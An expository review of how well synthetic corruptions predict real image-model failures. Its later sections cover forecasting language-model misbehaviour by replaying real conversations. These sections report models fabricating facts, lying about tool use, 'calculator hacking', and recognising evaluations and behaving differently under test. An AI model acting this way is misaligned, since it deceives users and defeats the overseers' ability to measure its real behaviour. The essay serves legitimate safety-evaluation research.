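*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to see whether models that withstand synthetic corruptions also cope with unaltered pictures from new sources. The natural test sets included ImageNetV2 (a 2019 rebuild of the ImageNet test set), objects photographed against varied backgrounds, and video frames.

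A model that is more accurate on ordinary pictures is usually more accurate on new ones too. To remove this effect, they defined effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

Here acc₁ is the accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is the accuracy on the shifted one, and β(acc₁) is the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. The function β comes from a line fitted to models without special robustness training, after a logarithmic transformation of both accuracies.

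In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted pictures, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. If ordinary models with the same standard accuracies reach 68% and 79% on the shifted pictures, effective robustness is +7 points for the first model and −3 for the second. The second model still makes fewer errors on the shifted pictures, so a company that expects only such pictures should choose it if all errors are equally serious. Effective robustness helps show whether a training method improves accuracy on shifted pictures by more than the gain expected from higher standard accuracy alone.

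Among models with robustness training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to synthetic corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors than others, but training on them did not produce substantial effective robustness on newly collected datasets. Training on much more varied data sometimes helped a little. In the best case on ImageNetV2, it reduced the accuracy drop from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

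### Choosing a better mix of corruptions

The low correlation might come from a poor selection of corruptions. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) investigated this with 40 candidate corruptions in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*. They first measured how much each pair of corruptions overlaps by checking how well training on one protects a network against the other. If training on noise gives 80% of the protection against blur that training on blur gives, and the reverse figure is 60%, the overlap is their average, 0.7.

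They then sorted the 40 corruptions into six groups with similar patterns of overlap, including blurs, changes in lighting and colour distortions. For each of six designs, they drew 1,000 random selections of corruptions. They measured how strongly the average drop in accuracy on a selection correlated, across 21 models, with the drop in accuracy on five natural test sets.

Selections of six corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when three came from each of two groups, and 0.72 when one came from each of the six groups. With three from each of the six groups, the average was 0.75. Unbalanced selections had lower correlations. ImageNet-C and its companion ImageNet-P, which contains sequences of slightly changing pictures, averaged between 0.65 and 0.70.

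The gains were larger on some test sets. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, the largest balanced selections averaged 0.71, while neither older benchmark exceeded 0.57. But on ImageNetV2, both older benchmarks did better than the new selections.

Variety and balance therefore seem to help, but 21 models are too few to estimate the correlations precisely. Even if the models were independent, a measured correlation of 0.75 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.47 to 0.89. They are not independent, because most are standard networks or specially trained versions of them.

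### Artificial and real bad weather

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) provides a closer comparison for the robot than drawings or rebuilt test sets do. It covers semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns every pixel to a class such as road or person. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues took models trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes in ordinary weather, and tested them on Cityscapes pictures with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3. They also tested the models on ACDC, a collection of real street scenes at night and in rain, snow and fog.

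The score was the overlap between predicted and correct regions, divided by their combined area and averaged over the classes. The average score over all synthetic corruptions had a correlation of 0.76 with the score on ACDC. Individual conditions varied widely:

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
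| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that artificial frost and real fog may affect models in similar ways, since the frost corruption lays a partly transparent picture of frost over the scene. The result could also be due to chance, and researchers would have to confirm it on another set of models before relying on frost to test for fog. The low figure for night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption makes pictures lighter and so imitates darkness poorly.

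The study lists 26 combinations of network design and feature extractor trained on Cityscapes. If these were independent, the 95% interval would be about −0.04 to 0.65 for the fog correlation and 0.72 to 0.94 for the snow correlation. The data therefore support artificial snow as a predictor but do not show whether artificial fog has any predictive value.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy "for relative analysis", meaning for comparing models. They also write that researchers need not go out to photograph the real conditions, but a correlation of 0.35 for fog is much too weak to support that. The group's larger benchmark, *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), repeats the claim that synthetic corruptions can serve as a proxy. It tests 61 object detectors, the kind of model that the robot uses, but only with synthetic corruptions, so it does not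 compare the results with those in real weather.

### Real cameras and real light

Bad pictures can come from the camera as well as the weather. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room. They photographed each one many times with the ceiling lamps on or off, varying the sensor's sensitivity, the shutter speed and the lens opening. The resulting 202,000 photographs form ImageNet-ES.

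In one experiment, training a ResNet-50 with two strong forms of digital alteration, AugMix and DeepAugment, raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4% compared with milder alterations, but lowered it on ImageNet-ES from 50.4% to 49.1%. The decrease may be due to chance, but the gain on ImageNet-C clearly did not carry over to ImageNet-ES. Replacing half of the training pictures with real photographs from the studio raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 49.6% to 55.8%, but on ImageNet-C only from 51.0% to 51.8%.

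A second comparison seems to contradict the first. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment reached 61.4% on ImageNet-ES, compared with 50.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. But the augmented network also trained on a much larger set of images, which may explain the improvement.

The results also depend heavily on the camera settings:

| Model | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | Average of 27 manual settings | Best manual setting |
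|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.3% | 62.0% | 66.2% | 86.8% |
| SwinV2-T | 90.7% | 54.2% | 63.1% | 86.8% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

SwinV2-T is 2.4 points more accurate than EfficientNet-B3 on the original pictures but 7.8 points less accurate with automatic exposure, so clean accuracy can be misleading even for comparing models. The figures for the best setting are somewhat inflated because Baek and colleagues picked that setting using the test results.

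A test that uses a real camera is not necessarily representative either. The average over manual settings counts all 27 combinations equally, though no photographer or robot would use them equally often. The pictures are also shown on a screen, which emits light, unlike most objects. A later collection, ImageNet-ES Diverse, uses printed pictures under six kinds of lighting, according to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025). *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025), which introduced the collection, criticises earlier work for relying on simulated sensors that generalise poorly to real shifts.

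*ImageNet-C* and real photographs usually start from different pictures, so results on them are harder to compare. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) tests 44 models on the same 1,000 images after they have been synthetically corrupted, photographed on a screen under 54 conditions, or photographed as prints under 162 conditions. Differences between the results therefore cannot come from the choice of original images.

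### Why the results disagree

The correlations are easier to compare as shares of model pairs that a simulation ranks correctly. If both scores follow bell curves, a correlation of r corresponds to a share of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

A useless test would get 50% of pairs right.

| Study | Scores compared | Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues | Effective robustness: corruptions and ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | 58% |
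| Laugros and colleagues | Loss of accuracy: ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2 | at least 0.86 | at least 83% |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Segmentation score: all corruptions and ACDC | 0.76 | 77% |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Segmentation score: artificial and real fog | 0.35 | 61% |

Much of the gap between the first two rows probably comes from clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues removed its influence, while Laugros and colleagues did not. Suppose corrupted accuracy and accuracy on new pictures each have a correlation of 0.9 with clean accuracy, and a correlation of 0.85 with each other. The correlation that remains after controlling for clean accuracy is

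$$\frac{0.85 - 0.9 \times 0.9}{1 - 0.9^2} = 0.21.$$

These invented figures give both a high and a low correlation for the same models. Laugros and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy losses are comparable only between models with similar clean accuracy, and write that their models meet this condition. But their set includes ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, whose clean error rates are 30.2% and 23.9% according to Hendrycks and Dietterich.

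A company that has no other test can use a corruption score to choose a model, even if the score mostly reflects general quality. If the company already knows each model's clean accuracy, only the correlation that remains after controlling for that accuracy shows whether the corruption test adds information. The comparison with ACDC did not control for clean performance, so it does not show whether a corruption test adds information about performance in bad weather.

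The segmentation study compares networks designed between 2015 and 2023, and almost any test can separate very weak models from very strong ones. But a company usually chooses among a few good candidates. If their simulated scores vary half as much as those of the full set, and the relation between simulated and real scores is otherwise the same, a correlation of 0.76 falls to 0.50. The simulation then ranks only about two thirds of pairs of models correctly.

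The kind of shift also differs. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs, not foggy or badly exposed ones, so there is no obvious reason for performance on images with artificial fog to predict performance on ImageNetV2. The low correlation that Taori and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence against using artificial snow to predict performance in real snow.

Finally, the task can change how errors accumulate. *Failure or Drift?* (2026) examines systems that work out a camera's position from video while building a map. One bad frame can distort the map and all later positions, so corruptions that imitate single frames well may still not predict real performance. The study judges synthetic corruptions by whether they reproduce the type of failure and the ranking of the methods, and does not require the size of the errors to match.

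### A correct ranking with wrong error rates

Even a perfect ranking leaves the error rates unknown. Suppose three detectors miss the following shares of people in fog:

| Detector | Artificial fog | Real fog |
|---|---|---|
| E | 2% | 6% |
| F | 3% | 9% |
| G | 4% | 12% |

The correlation is exactly 1, and a company that chooses E based on the simulation gets the best detector. But if the company tolerates a miss rate of at most 5%, all three detectors meet that limit in the simulation and exceed it in real fog. Correlation doesn't measure such differences, because multiplying all the real rates by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves it unchanged.

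Wrong error rates can even lead to the wrong choice between two detectors if one costs more. If each miss causes a loss of 50, replacing G with E reduces the average loss per foggy picture of a person by 1 in the simulation and by 3 in real fog. If the extra cost of E is equivalent to a loss of 2 per such picture, G looks better in the simulation, although E is the better choice in real fog.

Training can change the ratio of real to simulated miss rates, so the company cannot simply multiply every detector's simulated rate by three. Suppose the developers train G on artificial fog, which lowers its simulated miss rate from 4% to 1.5% but its real one only from 12% to 11%. G now ranks first in the simulation but is still the worst in real fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the ImageNet-C corruptions because they would then overestimate a model's robustness. The experiment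 with AugMix and DeepAugment suggests that training on other digital alterations can have a similar effect.

### Calibration against field data

To turn simulated error rates into estimates of real ones, the robot company would have to do roughly the following:

1. Use footage from service to measure how often each condition occurs and how strong it is.
2. Adjust the simulator until its severities match these measurements.
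3. Collect and label real pictures from each important condition, over many days and streets.
4. Run several detectors on the real and simulated pictures, and fit a relation between the two error rates.
5. Check that relation on a detector and a town that played no part in the fitting.

*CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, carries out part of the second step. It compares artificial rain and snow with labelled photographs of real weather. At each severity, a chosen image statistic must fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of its values in the real photographs. The paper states that this checks only appearance and does not show that rankings hold in real weather.

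Developers cannot judge a simulator by eye, because images that look similar to people may affect a model differently. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) points out that equal nominal levels of degradation may affect models differently, and that better-looking pictures do not always lead to better detection. In the comparison with ACDC, artificial snow looked different from real snow to a human but still predicted performance well. Baek and colleagues found that the camera settings with the highest accuracy sometimes produced pictures too pale for people to interpret easily.

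The third step is expensive but feasible. Estimating a 6% miss rate with a relative standard error of 20% takes about 390 independent encounters with people in fog. If only 1% of encounters are foggy, a random sample would need about 39,000 encounters to include that many. The company should therefore drive on foggy days and use weights to correct for oversampling fog.

With those labels, the company can estimate the detector's real miss rate directly, without the simulation. Calibration is useful when the company wants to test the next version without waiting for fog. It should still collect a few new labels, because a change in training may have changed the ratio between real and simulated errors.

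### Where simulation works well

A simulation lets developers change one condition and keep everything else fixed. If they compare the same street scene with and without artificial fog, only the fog can have changed the detector's output. Mahin and colleagues could not make this kind of comparison because their clear and adverse images came from different collections. Developers can also increase the severity step by step to find where a detector starts to fail, without risking a robot hitting a pedestrian.

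Hendrycks and Dietterich used such comparisons to find specific weaknesses and possible remedies. ResNet-50's error was 89% of AlexNet's for frosted-glass blur but 57% for brightness. Evening out local contrast before classification, together with some further training, reduced ResNet-50's average relative error from 76.7% to 74.5% and slightly improved its accuracy on clean pictures. When a picture gradually changed size over a sequence of frames, ResNet-18's prediction changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

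These tests reveal faults even if nobody knows how often the conditions occur. They also help separate faults that look alike in a summary score. *CrowdCC* keeps corruptions that produce similar rankings of models, because they can arise at different points between the lens and the stored file and may need different repairs. A wiper can remove drops from the robot's lens, but noise in the dark may require a better sensor, even if both cause the same number of misses.

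## Estimating language model failure rates from replayed conversations

For a chatbot, the input is the whole conversation so far, including the model's earlier replies and any tool results. The output is its next reply. Input noise is anything that distorts what the user meant to convey before it reaches the model, such as a typing error, a clumsy paraphrase or a symptom the user forgot to mention. Researchers can produce such noise artificially, as they do with fog, but then they need to know whether it resembles what people write.

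### Typing errors, tone and missing details

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested how the style of a patient's message affects medical advice. They used a language model to alter thousands of patient notes, for example by adding typing errors, extra spaces, anxious wording or slang, without changing the clinical facts. According to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, four language models advised patients to manage at home 7 to 9 percent more often after such changes. Slang and dramatic expressions had the largest effect. The models also made about 7 percent more errors for female patients.

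A follow-up found errors in the opposite direction. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked five models and ten physicians whether patients should stay at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral. The correct answer was the majority vote of three physicians on the original message. On the original messages, GPT-4o was right in 91.7% of cases and the physicians in 90.5%. Rewriting messages in a colourful tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. Most models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and altered messages often made this worse. It is unclear why the direction changed, because the two studies used different sets of models and different reference answers. The direction affects the risk because telling a sick patient to stay at home usually does far more harm than an unnecessary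 appointment.

Rewriting a message might also change its medical meaning, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same after the change. Averaged over four kinds of change, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2. The physicians gained 0.8 points, but the comparison favours them because the team selected cases in which their majority recommendation was stable. GPT-4o also wrote the altered messages, so they are a textual form of synthetic corruption, and nobody measured how often patients write that way.

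Missing details can cause more failures than writing style. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to name relevant conditions and choose what to do. When three language models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than a control group, most of whom used web searches or their own knowledge.

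Both the models and the users left out information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, and the users often failed to include it in their answers. In 16 of 30 transcripts the team examined, the user's first message lacked necessary details. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

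Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a language model simulating the patient. The simulated patients scored better than the real participants, and the two groups' results correlated only weakly. Records of real conversations avoid this problem because they already contain typing errors, odd phrasing and omissions in their natural proportions. A developer who added artificial typing errors to these records would count that noise twice.

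### Generating the next reply with a new model

OpenAI announced a method based on such records in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Generate the next reply with the new model, in software that imitates the live service.
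3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour and apply it to the replies. The share of replies flagged is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

In symbols, the forecast for behaviour c is

$$\hat r_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_c\big(h_i, f(h_i)\big),$$

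where hᵢ is a conversation from the old model's users, f(hᵢ) is the new model's reply, and G_c is 1 if the grader finds the behaviour and 0 otherwise. This is an ordinary Monte Carlo estimate, and the sampled conversations take the place of a written operational profile. It will be accurate if people talk to the new model much as they did to the old one, the simulated service behaves like the real one, and the grader is reliable.

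The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four successive models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). The team tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the others are forms of misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against the developers' intentions, such as inventing search results. GPT-5 graded the replies.

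The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered predictions on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulation and registered its final predictions on April 20, after the release but before it first looked at the outcomes on April 21.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The least demanding test of a method is whether it correctly predicts that a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with "challenging prompts", a collection of real user messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. They could compare the two for nine categories of harmful content across three changes of model, which gives 27 cases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of these cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%),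 and challenging prompts in 7 (54%).

That comparison somewhat overstates the simulation's advantage. Nobody knows before release which rates will change by that much, and across all 27 cases the simulation got 20 directions right and challenging prompts got 16. Three of the six errors by challenging prompts in the earlier comparison were ties for extremist content, where the test found no failures in any model and so could not predict a change. GPT-5.4 was the only model with blind forecasts, and both methods got 7 of its 9 directions right, so the simulation's lead across all 27 cases comes entirely from the retrospective forecasts.

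The method also forecasts the rates themselves. Here are six of the 20 for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
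| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The forecast for help with violent wrongdoing was exact, and the one for lying about tools captured a threefold rise. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation forecast a fall in this behavior, but it was 21 times as common as predicted. Sampling error cannot explain a miss of that size. If the forecast used all of the roughly 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2, the predicted rate of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three replies, which gives an exact 95% interval with an upper limit of 4.4 per 100,000.

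OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 forecasts for three models, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. These figures are less impressive than they sound because some behaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same. The median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both.

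The preregistered comparison with the assumption of no change used a score that penalises forecasts under which the observed result is improbable. For a predicted rate p and an observed rate θ, it is

$$-\big[\theta \ln p + (1-\theta)\ln(1-p)\big],$$

averaged over the 20 categories. Lower scores are better. Deployment simulation had the lower score in 11 categories but not on average, and the test gave no evidence that it was better (p = 0.66). In the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it had the smaller error in 8. In the 9 more stable categories, it did so in only 3.

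Common behaviours have the greatest influence on this score. The simulation would have had the better average if fabricated facts, for which its forecast was much too low, had been left out. The score gives no extra weight to severe harm, so a poor forecast for extremist content barely affects it. A developer who cares most about rare but serious behaviours could reasonably prefer the simulation despite the negative result.

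The team corrected two mistakes after seeing the outcomes. They had miscopied the GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. The other mistake concerned the rates predicted from challenging prompts. After both corrections, the simulation predicted the rate better than challenging prompts did in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory.

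Turning the forecasts into estimates of deployment risk requires a loss for each behaviour, which the study does not assign. If all 20 behaviours had a loss of 1, the simulation's forecast risk would be about 1,222 per 100,000 replies, compared with an actual risk of 1,444. Assuming no change would give 1,206. The simulation's total is only 15% too low because overestimates of some behaviours partly cancel underestimates of others. For the 11 categories of harmful content, its total is 29% too low, so a company with a strict limit on such content would need a safety margin.

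### Changed conversations or an unfaithful simulation

A forecast can be wrong because users bring different conversations to the new model or because the simulated service differs from the real one. After release, the team could separate these causes by replaying conversations with GPT-5.4 using GPT-5.4 itself. Let r(A→B) be the rate when model A writes the next reply in conversations with model B. Then

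$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{real rate}} = \frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{\text{real rate}}.$$

The first factor compares old and new conversations in the same simulation, and the second compares simulated and real replies to the same kind of conversation. If the simulation halves a rate while the change in conversations doubles it, the errors cancel and the forecast is correct only by chance.

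The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the biggest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the simulation must account for a factor of at least 8 of the total of 21 for calculator hacking. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the test replies and the software behind the live service, and it has since corrected the difference. Tools are harder to imitate because a web search today can return different pages than it did a month ago.

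OpenAI considers this good news because software is easier to fix than a change in what users ask. But the split describes only one change of model. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 misbehaved at similar rates in many categories, and a model with new abilities could attract very different conversations. The way people use a model also changes over time. In the typical category, the misbehavior rate varied more from week to week with one model than between successive models, although updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this. The team concludes that the most recent conversations are probably the best to replay.

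### Replaying public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI cannot see its users' conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors shared their chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts of behaviour rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a behaviour 63.9% of the time.

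*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that the replay also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about its real rate, even though the old chats came from models that didn't have this failure. Prediction errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely related to work with tools as for the others. This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

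Outsiders usually also cannot see a model's chain of thought, which is the text it writes before its answer. Some graders need this text. For example, a false claim counts as a fabricated fact only if it contradicts what the model wrote in its reasoning. In the main study, the average error for misalignment categories was a factor of 3.1 without access to the chain of thought and 2.5 with it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

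Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations with 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an auditing tool by the AI company Anthropic that uses invented scenarios, and both methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. Both rankings may mostly reflect general model quality, just as clean accuracy can explain agreement between image tests. Sheahan and Carroll also warn that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, may favour other OpenAI models. Replacing it with o3 changed the order of only 5 of 105 pairs, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this does not rule out such a bias.

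### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The definition of deployment risk treats the model as a function of its input and assumes that test inputs can stand in for real ones. This fails if the model behaves differently whenever an input looks like a test. Let q be the share of inputs that the model takes for tests, $r_{\text{test}}$ its failure rate on those, and $r_{\text{real}}$ its failure rate on the rest. Its overall failure rate is

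$$R = q\,r_{\text{test}} + (1-q)\,r_{\text{real}}.$$

Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of the conversations it classifies as tests and in 1% of all others. If it classifies 5% of real conversations as tests, its failure rate in use is about 0.96%. If it classifies every conversation in an evaluation as a test, the estimated failure rate will be 0.1%, however many questions the developers ask. Importance weights can't correct this, because the sample contains no inputs that the model classifies as real.

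Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 recognises different tests. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a finished conversation came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of traditional evaluations as tests, mostly because of their format, such as exam-style questions. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. In most of the real conversations labelled as tests, users were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

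This measures whether the model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it thinks about testing while it works, so the team also searched the chain of thought. In 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from two groups of alignment tests, GPT-5.2 wrote that someone was evaluating its alignment. It did so in only 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about oversight more generally in 62% to 76% of samples from the alignment tests and 0.12% of real conversations. All the rates for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations.

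In that experiment, GPT-5.2 continued conversations that GPT-5.2 had begun. When a new model is tested, it continues conversations begun by its predecessor, and the older model's style might reveal that it is being tested. Some evidence suggests otherwise. The rate forecast from the simulation for GPT-5.4 mentioning that it was being evaluated was 2.7 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 2.2. But searching the chain of thought misses any suspicion that the model doesn't write down. OpenAI says in its safety documentation for the later model GPT-6 Astra that developers need auditing techniques that do not rely on the chain of thought.

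### Agents whose actions change later inputs

An agent is a model that works through a task by using tools, for example by editing files and running programs. Each action affects what it receives next, so the company cannot draw all the inputs from a fixed distribution in advance. The probability of a whole run is

$$P(\text{run}) = \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; p(o_t \mid h_t, a_t),$$

where $h_t$ is everything that has happened so far, $a_t$ the agent's next action and $o_t$ the result it gets back. A replayed conversation supplies the starting point, and the new model supplies π, its probabilities for each action. The results must come from somewhere else as soon as the new model does something that the old one did not.

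Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the very damage that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model invent the results of tool calls. They gave it several aids:

- the original run, so that it could repeat recorded results for identical actions
- a copy of the program code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
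- a database of earlier tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

The team tried this with about 120,000 runs by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for the company's employees. A judge based on GPT-5.4 received one real and one simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

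GPT-5.4 also produced the simulated tool results, so the judge may overlook flaws that a different model or a person would notice. Comparing simulated and real failure rates is a better check. When GPT-5.4 continued its own recorded runs, the two rates were similar, roughly within the margin of error. The team also made forecasts for the next model, GPT-5.5, but the paper does not compare them with that model's behaviour after release.

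Small flaws in simulated tool results could add up over long tasks, which can contain hundreds of tool calls. If each simulated result had a 1% chance of making the agent act differently than it would have in reality, this would happen at least once in 87% of runs with 200 calls. The overall failure rate might still be right, but the study tested only the final turn of each run.

### Graders, missing users and outside checks

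These rates count what a grader flags, so they include false alarms and leave out missed cases, like the positive answers of a diagnostic model. For rare behaviours, even a tiny false alarm rate matters. Suppose the true rate is 20 per 100,000 replies and the simulation produces 10. A grader that detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 10 harmless replies per 100,000 would measure 28 and 19. The forecast would appear too low by a factor of about 1.5, when the true factor is 2. If the grader misses half of all cases in both samples, the forecast can match the measured rate even though both are half the true rate. The team had validated its graders for earlier safety reports, but the comparison after release cannot reveal errors that affect both samples equally.

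The conversations also leave out much of the models' use. For the ChatGPT forecasts, the team excluded business accounts, access through other companies' software, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. Someone who wants help with a crime may well choose a temporary chat. The rates after release come from the same filtered traffic, so they cannot be used to check the forecasts for the excluded use.

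OpenAI says that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Rarer failures need targeted tests or methods such as importance sampling. The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. It would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that behaviour is fairly common and is the only new one on which the search has been tested.

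Each simulation also ends after one reply, so it cannot include a user who follows bad advice or becomes more attached to the chatbot over several weeks. Preliminary trials with several simulated turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but a language model would have had to play the user, which the medical trial showed can work poorly. People may also start using a new model for tasks they never gave the old one. The rates for GPT-5.4 come from the second and third weeks after its release, too early to include habits that take months to form.

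OpenAI already uses the approach in its releases. In its system card for GPT-5.5, the safety report published with the model, it again estimates rates of harmful content from traffic that resembles real use. However, all the evidence for the method's accuracy comes from OpenAI, and no independent group appears to have replicated it. Outsiders can replay WildChat with any model they can access, but only the developer, or an auditor with access to the logs, can compare the results with what happened in use. An auditor could also have people check a sample of the grader's decisions, including replies the grader did not flag.
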